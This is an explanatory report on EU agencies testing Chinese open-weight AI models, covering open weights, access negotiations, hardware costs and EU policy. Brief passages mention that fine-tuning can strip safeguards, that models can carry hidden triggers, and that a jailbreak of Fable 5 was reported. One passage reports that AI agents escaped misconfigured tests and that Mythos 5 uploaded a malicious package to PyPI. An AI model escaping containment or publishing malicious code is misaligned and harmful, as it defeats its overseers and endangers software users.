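# The testing of Chinese open-weight AI models by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre

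## What are open-weight models, and what do ENISA and the JRC do?

In October 2026, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, confirmed for the first time that they are testing AI models from China (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). The models are open-weight, which means that their developers have put the trained models on the internet, where anyone can download, run and change them.

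### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers. The program turns text into numbers, combines these with the numbers on the list in layer after layer of multiplication and addition, and predicts what text comes next. The numbers on the list are the model's weights, also called parameters. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions are good. Whatever the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone who has them has the model. Everyone else can only send questions to someone who has them. This is why *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, treats the release of weights as the central question in debates about openness.

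V4.1-Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) released in September, has a list of 552 billion weights. Each step uses only some of them (8 billion when the model processes input, 16 billion when it generates output), so the model needs little computation for its size. But a computer still has to store the whole list. The published files use about one byte per weight, so they take up about 550 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory can hold.

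Running an open-weight model is not difficult with suitable hardware. DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and the page lists the few commands needed to start it. The model has a permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026). Users can run it without a DeepSeek account and without DeepSeek's knowledge.

Publishing the weights also lets outside researchers record the calculations that lead to an answer, whereas a customer of an online service sees only the answer. But nobody can work out how a model will behave by reading 552 billion numbers, so people still learn about open-weight models mostly by giving them tasks and watching what happens.

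Anyone with the weights can also continue training the model on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital might do this to make a model better at medical notes. Someone else might do it to remove the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, and CFG says this takes very little money or effort. CFG also points to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. A test result for the file that DeepSeek published may therefore not hold for the altered copy that a company uses. The developer also cannot recall the original weights, because people who have copied them can keep and share the copies indefinitely.

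A downloaded model also has the advantage of staying the same, whereas a provider can change the model behind an online service. From 14 September 2026, DeepSeek answered every request for its older V4-Pro model with V4.1-Flash instead. Customers who had tested V4-Pro in August were then using a different model, but anyone who had downloaded its weights could keep running it. A second laboratory can therefore repeat a test on exactly the model that the first one used, provided that the first one recorded which file it was. That record needs to identify the exact version, because models with the same name can differ. By 20 October, DeepSeek had already released another version of V4.1-Flash, labelled 1017, according to Brand and Lambert's regular survey of open models, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026).

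People often call these models "open source", but they are usually less open than the term implies. Open-source software comes with the source code, from which a programmer can rebuild the program. Rebuilding a model requires the training data and training code as well as the weights, and most developers keep at least the data to themselves. Brand and Lambert report one exception, the American chip company Nvidia, which releases the vast majority of the data behind its Nemotron models. With the weights alone, an outsider can use and alter a model but cannot check what went into it. Licences also vary, and Brand and Lambert find DeepSeek's choice of the MIT licence notable because other developers' terms are becoming more restrictive.

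Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or with its developer's permission. The best American models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed.

### The app and the downloaded model

"Using Chinese AI" can mean quite different things. When a person types a question into DeepSeek's app, DeepSeek receives the question and any attached documents, and runs the model on servers it controls. What happens to that data depends on the company's policies and the laws that bind it. The same is true when a business connects its own software to DeepSeek's paid service.

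A person who downloads the weights and runs them on their own machine sends DeepSeek nothing. The text stays on that machine, and the model can work without an internet connection, unless the user gives it tools that connect to outside services. A European company can also download the Chinese weights, run them on its servers and sell access. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) describes how the French AI developer Mistral offers the Chinese model GLM alongside its own. The customer then has to trust Mistral with the data, but not GLM's developer.

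The worry that data will end up in China applies to the app and the developer's online service. Running the model locally largely removes it, but doesn't change the model's skills, errors and political slant, which come from training and are present in every copy of the weights.

### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek is the Chinese developer best known in the West. Its current model is V4.1-Flash, and the company has said that a larger V4.1-Pro will follow.

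Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen family and now releases some models with open weights and others without. Its flagship Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026, has 2.4 trillion weights. Alibaba kept them closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). In early December, Alibaba published the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as designed for local deployment. With 35 billion weights, it needs only a small fraction of the memory that V4.1-Flash does.

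The start-up Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. By mid-November it had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the rival models Alibaba compared with Qwen4-Max, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. The US government has put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts its access to American technology. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, also makes open models, and in October 2026 it had the top open model in a widely used ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis.

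Few people dispute that China leads in open weights. Stanciuc notes that when Mistral launched Large 4 in October, it pitched the model as the strongest open-weight system built outside China. Why China leads is less clear. One reason is that the strongest American developers keep their best models closed, which leaves less competition. Another is probably commercial. CFG lists several motives any developer might have for giving weights away, including getting other firms to build on its technology and raising demand for its other products. That would make sense for Alibaba, which also sells the computing power that models run on. Government policy may matter as well. Marielle Düh's *Beyond the Race*, published in Green European Journal in November 2026, interprets China's moves as aimed mainly at spreading its AI widely and gaining influence abroad, and less at reaching "superintelligence"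 first. This is an inference from how China behaves, and it does not show that the government asked any company to publish anything.

It is also uncertain whether the releases will continue as before. Qwen4-Max is one sign of a change. Another is an October 2026 proposal from China's commerce ministry to require developers to get government approval before sharing frontier AI models internationally. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about the proposal was overblown because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. Others worry that an approval system will be easy to tighten once it exists. Models that people have already downloaded would remain available either way.

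### ENISA, the JRC and the AI Office

ENISA dates from 2004 and has its headquarters in Athens, with other offices in Heraklion and Brussels. Juhan Lepassaar directs the agency, which is small, with a staff of 106 according to its European Union profile. ENISA's *What we do* describes its mission as achieving a high common level of cybersecurity across the Union, which it pursues largely by giving technical advice and assistance to member states and EU bodies.

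ENISA's present powers come from *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Cybersecurity Act. Articles 5 to 12 list the agency's tasks. It advises on cybersecurity law and helps governments apply it. It runs exercises, including a large one every two years, and supports the national teams that respond to attacks. It also drafts the schemes under which products can earn a European cybersecurity certificate. None of these tasks allows it to fine a company or ban a product. Article 9 is the best fit for testing AI models. Under it, ENISA must "perform analyses of emerging technologies" and assess how innovations will affect cybersecurity, so it hardly needs a special reason to test a new kind of software that may help both attackers and defenders.

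ENISA is an agency separate from the Commission, and the regulation requires it to act independently. Each of the 27 member states appoints one voting member of ENISA's management board, and the Commission appoints two. The Commission gives an opinion on the agency's work programme, but the board adopts the programme. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a full reform of the agency's mandate. The proposal also covers technology suppliers controlled by countries that pose cybersecurity concerns.

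The JRC, by contrast, is a department of the European Commission. It began under the Euratom Treaty as a nuclear research centre and now covers almost every field in which the EU makes policy, but it has no power to regulate. The Commission says the JRC's research gives policymakers independent advice. This must mean scientific independence, since the JRC answers to a commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, like any other department.

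The JRC has a long record in AI. Its scientists helped define terms such as "general-purpose AI" for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and advised during the negotiations over it, according to the JRC's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026). In 2025 the JRC launched a Scientific AI Hub, whose planned work includes assessing how well AI models perform for scientific research. JRC researchers also study AI benchmarking, the practice of scoring models on standard sets of tasks. The JRC's *Transparency & oversight* lists a paper on nine challenges in benchmarking.

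The AI Office, also part of the Commission, is the body that can punish a model's developer. It has more than 125 staff, including a unit for AI safety, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many different purposes and include all the main Chinese families. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from a developer, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The office prefers to begin with technical talks and reserves these powers for cases where talks fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’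 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

Recalling an open-weight model has limited effect. The office could press the developer to take down its files and stop offering the model in Europe, but it could not remove the copies already on other people's machines.

The JRC and the AI Office work closely together. Between September 2024 and June 2025 the JRC coordinated a group of outside experts working on how to tell which models count as general-purpose and which pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Joint Research Centre (2025) reports that it did this with the AI Office and that the results informed the Commission's guidelines for developers. Researchers from the two have also written jointly on how to weigh what an evaluation reveals against the burden it imposes. So if the JRC found something alarming in a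 Chinese model, it could tell colleagues at the AI Office, who could act on it. ENISA could pass a finding to the Commission or to national governments as advice, and they would decide what to do.

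## What did the two bodies confirm, and what did they leave out?

As far as the public knows, neither body has reached any result yet, alarming or otherwise. Everything known about the tests comes from three officials who spoke to Politico in early October 2026. Stanciuc retold their remarks in The Next Web on Friday 9 October, and several other outlets followed. Stanciuc only paraphrases the officials, so the article's exact wording is not strong evidence of what they said.

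### The statements

Juhan Lepassaar, ENISA's executive director, told Politico in an interview on Wednesday 7 October that the agency was testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models. Stanciuc reports nothing else he said about them.

The JRC is a department of the European Commission. Commission spokesperson Maciej Berestecki said it is studying the Chinese models alongside leading ones from the United States and Europe to assess their abilities, shortcomings and risks. He said the JRC runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences. He added that the Commission does not plan to use the models in its daily work. None of the coverage quotes a scientist who is doing the testing.

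A second Commission official, whom Stanciuc does not name, said that safety and security are not the main focus of the JRC's tests.

Business AM's *Europese agentschappen onderzoeken Chinese AI-modellen en hun veiligheidsrisico’s* (2026), a Dutch-language article from Belgium, retells the same Politico story with some differences. It reports that ENISA is examining "several" Chinese models, where Stanciuc has "a couple", and describes the JRC's hardware as isolated as well as secure. Isolation could matter because a model on a computer with no outside connection cannot send anything out, but it also cannot look anything up, which rules out some kinds of test. However, Business AM uses terms loosely elsewhere, calling the models "open source frameworks", so Stanciuc's version is probably more reliable.

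### Two sets of tests

The officials described two projects, and they said much more about the JRC's than about ENISA's. News reports tend to treat the work as one EU project.

| | ENISA | JRC |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke about it | Juhan Lepassaar | Maciej Berestecki and a second Commission official |
| Chinese models | "A couple" | Number unknown |
| Other models | American models, which ENISA also has access to | Leading American and European systems, in the same study |
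| Stated aim | None reported | To learn about capabilities, shortcomings and risks, without a main focus on safety and security |
| Where the models run | Unknown | The JRC's own secure computers |
| Plans to use the models | Unknown | None for the Commission's daily work |

Lepassaar's interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, a week before the Politico interview, suggests why ENISA is interested. According to Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026), he said that models trained for cybersecurity on a lot of open-source code are often excellent at spotting vulnerabilities and reasonably good at exploiting them. Repairs tend to be slower and need more human work. He also said that criminals increasingly use AI models to find weaknesses in software.

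In a July 2026 paper on cybersecurity and frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), ENISA had already estimated that open-weight models might catch up with the frontier in 9 to 12 months, which would be spring or summer 2027. That gives ENISA good reason to check how far open models have come, and many of the models worth checking are Chinese because China leads in open weights. But this is an inference from ENISA's other work, and Lepassaar may have given Politico a different reason or none.

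The two Commission officials described the JRC study in ways that seem to conflict but can both be right. Berestecki said that the study looks at risks, and his colleague said that safety and security are not the main focus. Risks are one of three things on Berestecki's list, so the study can cover them without making them its main focus. "Risk" is also a broader term than "safety and security". A model that invents references, or that answers well in English and badly in Maltese, creates a risk for anyone who relies on it, but few people would call either fault a security problem.

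The published accounts show no real conflict, because in them Berestecki does not say that the JRC was testing the Chinese models to find out whether they are safe. The more natural reading is that the JRC is making a general comparison of leading models, including some Chinese ones, and that the comparison covers some risks. Such a comparison would not necessarily include searching the Chinese models for hidden triggers, which are inputs that make a model behave differently from how it behaves in ordinary use and testing, and nobody has said that it does.

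The context of the second official's remark is also unclear. Stanciuc reports it just after describing cases in which AI agents broke out of their test setups, so the official may have been answering a narrower question about whether those incidents had prompted the JRC's tests. The remark concerned only the JRC. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, so security is presumably the main focus of its own tests.

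### What the officials left out

No official named any Chinese model. The Commission had named American ones, however. On 10 September a spokesperson said that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. So the EU has no general rule against naming the models it tests. The difference may be that journalists knew which American models to ask about, because ENISA's effort to get access to Mythos had been in the news since spring. Stanciuc does not say whether Politico asked for the Chinese names or, if it did, whether the officials refused.

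The names of the tested models matter because Chinese open-weight models vary so much in size. If ENISA had tested only two small ones, a finding that "Chinese models" are weak at some task would be little evidence about the larger ones. The exact version of each model also matters.

The officials also gave no start date. Stanciuc writes that the two bodies "have started" testing, which suggests the work was fairly new, but it could have been days or months old. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash only in September, so if the tests began in the summer, they began on older models. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B came out in early December, so it cannot have been among the models the officials were talking about.

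It is also not known which tasks the models have to do. For ENISA, the obvious candidates are finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and repairing them. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. Results also depend on whether ENISA tests a model alone or as part of an agent. Lepassaar told ERR that an agent is a program that calls on a language model repeatedly, planning a step, checking the outcome and changing course, until it reaches its goal. The program determines which tools the model can use and how long it can keep trying, so the same model can do much better inside a well-built agent than when answering a single question.

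Scoring can change a result just as much. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of finding a certain flaw on each try, and that the tries are independent. A laboratory that allows one try will record a success 20 percent of the time. If it allows ten tries and counts any success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 percent, so it will record a success about 89 percent of the time. The first method suits a company that needs a reliable tool, while the second better represents an attacker who can try all night. A reader who sees only one of these percentages, without the number of tries, cannot tell how good the model is.

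Pulse-Z's *The benchmark game* describes a JRC report that found many AI benchmarks test narrow, single tasks that do not carry over to complex real-world situations. The report also criticised benchmarks for being closed, opaque and vulnerable to manipulation. By that standard, a JRC score for a Chinese model is of little use to outsiders unless the JRC also publishes the tasks and the method.

If a model refuses a tester's request to write an attack, the tester learns something about its safeguards but almost nothing about its skill. With an open-weight model, the tester can remove the safeguards and ask again, as a serious attacker would. A careful study would probably test the model both with and without its safeguards. The officials did not say which versions ENISA or the JRC tests.

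The JRC's comparison also leaves unclear whether its "leading American systems" are open or closed. The best ones are closed, so the JRC could test them only through their developers' services, which may add filters around the model. Amprazis (2026), in *Η ΕΕ δοκιμάζει κινεζικά μοντέλα AI* ("The EU is testing Chinese AI models"), refers to publicly available open-weight models from China, the United States and Europe. If the JRC compared only such models, the comparison is fairer but leaves out the strongest American ones. Berestecki's remarks, as Stanciuc reports them, are consistent with either possibility.

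Finally, nobody has promised to publish the findings, though ENISA could still share them privately. Before it released its July paper on frontier AI, it shared a version under embargo with its management board and the network of national teams that respond to cyberattacks, among others. It could do the same with test results, and might prefer to if they showed how to use a freely available model for an attack. Governments could then know a good deal about the tests that the public does not.

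### What the headlines added

Some coverage makes the tests sound like more than they are. Business AM wrote in a headline that European agencies "onderzoeken" Chinese models and their security risks. The Dutch verb can mean either "study" or "investigate", so a reader who relies on machine translation may well think there is an official investigation. A legal investigation would be a matter for the AI Office.

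The AI Office is doing work of that kind. By late August it had sent requests for information about systemic risk to more than 30 developers, according to a Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). The Commission has not published the full list, so Chinese companies may be on it. The enforcement news that October, though, was about incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, as in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In the published accounts, none of the three officials connected the tests with any of this.

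There is even less evidence of a ban. The closest thing to one is Berestecki's remark that the Commission does not plan to use the Chinese models in its daily work. Business AM words this slightly differently, saying the Commission is not building them into its operations. Both versions cover only the Commission's own use, and neither restricts companies, national governments or even ENISA. The Commission could also change its plans.

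Other coverage suggests instead that the EU is considering adopting Chinese AI. The picture description in Amprazis's article reads, in translation, "The EU sees China as an alternative for AI". Berestecki's remark counts against that, at least for the Commission, and Amprazis writes in the same article that the EU wants to avoid depending on American or Chinese providers. Stanciuc and Business AM both add that Europe may have to choose between the two. This is reasonable context, but it comes from the journalists. Neither reports an official saying that the tests will inform such a choice.

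A smaller and more common mistake is to apply a statement about one body to both. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, writes that "EU agencies" are evaluating the models on secure infrastructure. Berestecki said this only about the JRC, which is not an agency. ENISA is probably careful about where it runs the models too, but Lepassaar is not on record about it. Chang (2026), in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*, links the tests to the EU's plans for responding faster to cyberattacks. That is plausible for ENISA, but it fits poorly with what the second Commission official said about the JRC.

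The tests are also separate from the testing platform that the two bodies are building together. The European Commission announced the platform in July, and it was still unfinished when the officials spoke. The JRC is using its own computers for its current work.

### Since October

Chang's article appeared on 19 October. News searches up to early December 2026, mostly in English, found no later statement from ENISA or the Commission about the Chinese models, and no test results. The searches did not cover questions from members of the European Parliament, which would be worth checking because the Commission has to answer them and a member could ask which models the JRC is testing.

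ENISA has published other work in the meantime, but it does not report results from these tests. In November it released an assessment of cyber threats in the EU during 2025 and 2026. The assessment rated the threat level as "substantial" and pointed to both AI and geopolitical instability, according to Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*. The same week, Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) covered ENISA's view that AI is creating opportunities for both attackers and defenders. Assessments like these draw on events across many countries and industries and do not score particular models, so ENISA's general warnings about AI are not evidence that its testers found something in the Chinese models.

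The searches, including one in Chinese, also found no response from the Chinese government or any Chinese developer. There may never be one, because developers can't tell from the public statements whether their own models are involved, and the JRC didn't ask them for anything.

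## Why could the Chinese models be tested without asking anyone?

The JRC didn't need to ask DeepSeek for permission because the company's MIT licence had already given it to everyone. V4.1-Flash takes about an hour and a quarter to download on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Some other developers attach stricter terms, which a careful laboratory would read first, but that takes much less time than negotiating a licence.

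For the strongest American models, ENISA had to negotiate. Their developers let only approved users work with the models that are best at hacking, under conditions. The usual name for this practice is structured access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for instance, supplies verified defenders with a model specially trained for their work, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. (CERT-EU is the team that protects the EU institutions' own networks.)

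### How ENISA got access to American models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could outperform humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Raconteur reported that, by Anthropic's count, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic at first gave it only to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had a similar model. This programme, Project Glasswing, included no EU agency at the start and later grew to about 200 organisations.

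The Commission then held four or five meetings with Anthropic that did not get as far as discussing access, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. A European Parliament committee invited the company to a hearing on 6 May, but Anthropic declined, citing short notice. At the hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not treat the lack of access as an emergency. He pointed out that companies were already repairing their software with less sophisticated models, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

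George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission in the week of 11 May to offer a model that could also find and exploit flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found that the model performed about as well as Mythos on cyber tasks, according to Raconteur. In the same month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web.

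Anthropic made its own offer the weekend after it met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. It said ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access to Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The talks turned to how ENISA would keep its access secure, which a source quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* called the priority. That is understandable, since anyone who broke into ENISA's account would have a very good hacking tool.

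The US government stepped in before the two sides had finished. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Three days later, according to the Stimson Center, Amazon alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. The same afternoon Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

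Anthropic objected publicly in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. This is Anthropic's account, and the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter.

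Washington lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Fable 5 became available to the general public again, but Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 7 July that ENISA had already gained restricted access through Glasswing. This is hard to reconcile with the other reports and probably refers to the June offer. Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer might therefore have been unable to give ENISA access even if it wanted to.

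On 10 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September, so ENISA got it within about a week. Access to Mythos took five months from its announcement and over three from Anthropic's offer. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the US order came in the middle of its talks and ENISA already had a working arrangement with OpenAI when Astra came out.

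It is not clear what led to the agreement. The Commission had warned in May that it would use its new AI Act powers to get access from August if needed, but it has not said whether this warning or the pressure from Parliament made a difference.

ENISA's access to Mythos is also limited to defensive use and excludes the newer Mythos 5.1, Techzine reports. UK AISI did not get that version either, according to an unnamed insider. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA is testing, according to The Next Web. The version number doesn't identify the configuration, since the same model can run with different safeguards.

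It is harder to establish when ENISA got access to Google's models. Stanciuc wrote on 9 October that the agency "already has access" to them, but gave no date. According to CPO Magazine, Google had no programme like Glasswing in June. Regnier's September remarks mentioned only Anthropic and OpenAI, at least as reported in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), so ENISA might have gained access between 10 September and 9 October. But the news that day was about Anthropic, and Regnier had no particular reason to mention Google. Google also sells its Gemini models to the public, so "access" could just mean an ordinary account.

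### What a tester can do with each kind of access

A tester who uses a model through its developer's service sees only the text that comes back, and has to take the developer's word for which model produced it. For example, when a request to Fable 5 touched on a risky topic, Anthropic's system passed it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system notified users of the switch unless the request looked like distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible on 11 June, two days after the launch. A researcher who ran tests in those two days could have recorded some of Opus's answers as Fable's.

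A tester who has downloaded a model's weights can repeat a test on the same model a year later. The answers may still vary, because language models normally generate text partly at random. But the tester can turn the randomness off, or run the same task a hundred times and report how often the model succeeds.

Retraining is also much easier with the weights. A cybersecurity agency might want to know how dangerous a model becomes after a criminal group spends a month training it on examples of successful attacks. With an open-weight model, the agency can do that training itself and measure the difference. Developers of closed models sometimes sell retraining as a service, but they decide what customers may train the model to do, and few would let an outsider make it better at hacking.

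Having the weights also lets a tester study how the model works internally. If a model finds a flaw in a program, for instance, the tester can switch off parts of the network and see whether the model still finds it. This can help show whether the model worked out the answer or relied on a similar flaw in its training data. The work is slow, and the results are often ambiguous.

Privacy may matter most to ENISA. Testing whether a model can find flaws in the control software of a European power grid, for example, requires showing it that software. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the code must be sent there, and any flaws the model finds will be on those computers before anyone has repaired them. Anthropic kept customers' Fable data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. ENISA may have negotiated better terms for Mythos, since the two sides spent months on them, but the terms are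 not public. CERT-EU has written that running AI on one's own infrastructure gives "greater control, security and privacy".

A tester can also cut a local model off from the internet completely. A remote model needs at least a connection to its developer, and someone has to make sure that an AI agent under test can't use the network for anything else. Even the companies with the most practice make mistakes. On 9 September, the day before ENISA's access became public, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, according to The Next Web. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

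One advantage of negotiating access is that the developer can explain how it trained the model, help the testers get the best performance from it, and supply a version with fewer safeguards. The JRC asked the Chinese developers for nothing, so it presumably has only what they have published. Without DeepSeek or another developer checking the setup, a mistake that lowered a model's scores could go unnoticed.

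The larger drawback is that the best models are not available for download. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months. If that is right, ENISA can't find out what Mythos can do by testing a Chinese model. Testing open models still shows what anyone can do without permission, but ENISA needs access to closed models to learn what the most capable systems can do now.

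### What it costs to run a large model

Downloading a model is free, but running a large one costs money. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, about three times as many as V4.1-Flash. The weights take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each, or 0.8 terabytes if each is rounded to fit into half a byte.

For the model to work at a useful speed, the weights should fit into the memory of the specialised chips that do the calculations. One chip is far too small, so laboratories use servers that combine several, commonly eight. Whether V4-Pro fits depends on which chips the server has. These are the approximate figures for four types made by Nvidia, from oldest to newest:

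| Chip | Memory of eight chips | Room for 1.6 TB? | Room for 0.8 TB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.64 TB | No | No |
| H200 | 1.13 TB | No | Yes |
| B200 | 1.44 TB | No | Yes |
| B300 | 2.3 TB | Yes | Yes |

Besides the weights, the server's memory must hold the intermediate results a model stores for all the text it has read so far, which take up more space as the text gets longer. An agent searching a large program for flaws reads a lot of text, and a laboratory will want to run many such agents at once. On the B300 server, the one-byte version leaves about 0.7 terabytes for these results.

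Rounding saves memory but slightly changes the model. Half a byte can represent only 16 values, so many weights that were slightly different become the same. Often this barely affects the answers, particularly if the developer trained the model with rounding in mind. But a laboratory that shrinks a model to fit its server is testing something slightly different from the published file, and it should say so when it reports its results.

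A new eight-chip server costs several hundred thousand euros, while the electricity to run it costs about €67 a day, at 14 kilowatts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting a server is cheaper for a short study, but the laboratory then has to trust the company that owns the machine. Berestecki said that the JRC uses its own computers, which suggests that it doesn't have to rely on such a company.

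Retraining a model takes far more memory than running it. A common method for adjusting all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also has to store the planned change to each weight and a history of past changes. For V4-Pro that comes to 25.6 terabytes, which requires at least 12 of the B300 servers. Methods that leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on need much less memory. These would probably be enough to remove safeguards, and a criminal group can use them too.

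Anyone can test V4-Pro without permission, but not everyone can afford the hardware to run it. An EU institution can, while a small university department may have to use a model the size of Qwen4-35B-A3B.

### Plans for when access is refused or withdrawn

The European Commission wants negotiations like the one over Mythos to be less improvised. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presented on 7 July, it promised to work with ENISA on a European Blueprint for structured access. The Blueprint should guide developers on how to give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. It should contain separate eligibility criteria for public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers, and set security conditions to prevent undue risk. It should also encourage developers to tell the EU early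 about programmes they are planning.

The Commission writes that the Blueprint will not create new obligations for developers, and Bertuzzi's article describes the whole plan as offering little beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate. Guidance could still help with negotiating terms, which took longest in the Mythos case. If ENISA and Anthropic had had an agreed set of security conditions in June, they might have settled the terms sooner, though this would not have affected the US order.

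The Commission's plan, published less than four weeks after the June order, also addresses that problem. It says the Blueprint should include contingency measures for cases where a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access to a model, and should define what the EU would then do, but it does not spell the measures out. It mentions joint purchasing as a possible way to get timely access for general use, but a purchase contract would not have kept Mythos running on 13 June either. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that defenders need reliable, uninterrupted access if these models are to help them. Keeping a capable open-weight model ready as a substitute would work, though it would be a weaker model.

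The Commission planned to finish the Blueprint in the last quarter of 2026 and was still working on it with ENISA in September, according to Techzine.

An order like the one in June could not interrupt the JRC's tests of the Chinese models, because the JRC already had copies. However, Beijing or the developers could stop future releases. European testers could then keep using the models they had, but these would steadily fall behind, and the testers would have to negotiate for access to newer ones, this time with Chinese companies.

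## How do these tests differ from the EU's other AI testing?

The tests of Chinese models are one of several kinds of AI testing that the EU has begun or planned, and press reports often treat them as the same thing. ENISA and the JRC are also building a platform where organisations such as hospitals can try out AI tools for cybersecurity. The Commission wants a separate European evaluation capacity to start examining models for systemic risk in 2027. The AI Office can already evaluate models itself when enforcing the AI Act.

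| | Current tests | Testing platform | EU evaluation capacity | AI Office evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the testing | ENISA and the JRC, each on its own | The organisations that take part | A body still to be chosen in July 2026 | The AI Office or experts it appoints |
| Main question | What can the models do, and where do they fall short? (JRC; ENISA's aim is unknown) | Does an AI tool do a particular security job well? | Does a model pose systemic risks, and do its safeguards reduce them? | Does the developer comply with the Act, and does the model pose systemic risks? |
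| Start | October 2026 or earlier | Due by the end of 2026 | 2027 | Powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Possible result for the developer | No direct legal effect | No direct legal effect | A report that goes to the AI Office | Orders, fines, withdrawal or recall |

### The Action Plan

The platform and the evaluation capacity come from the European Commission's Action Plan of 7 July 2026. Most of the plan's nine key actions concern defending networks. For example, ENISA will write guidance on AI-powered attacks and run a pilot campaign to find sponsors for open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. The Commission will also hold a competition for AI systems that help repair flaws, because AI-assisted repair lags behind discovery.

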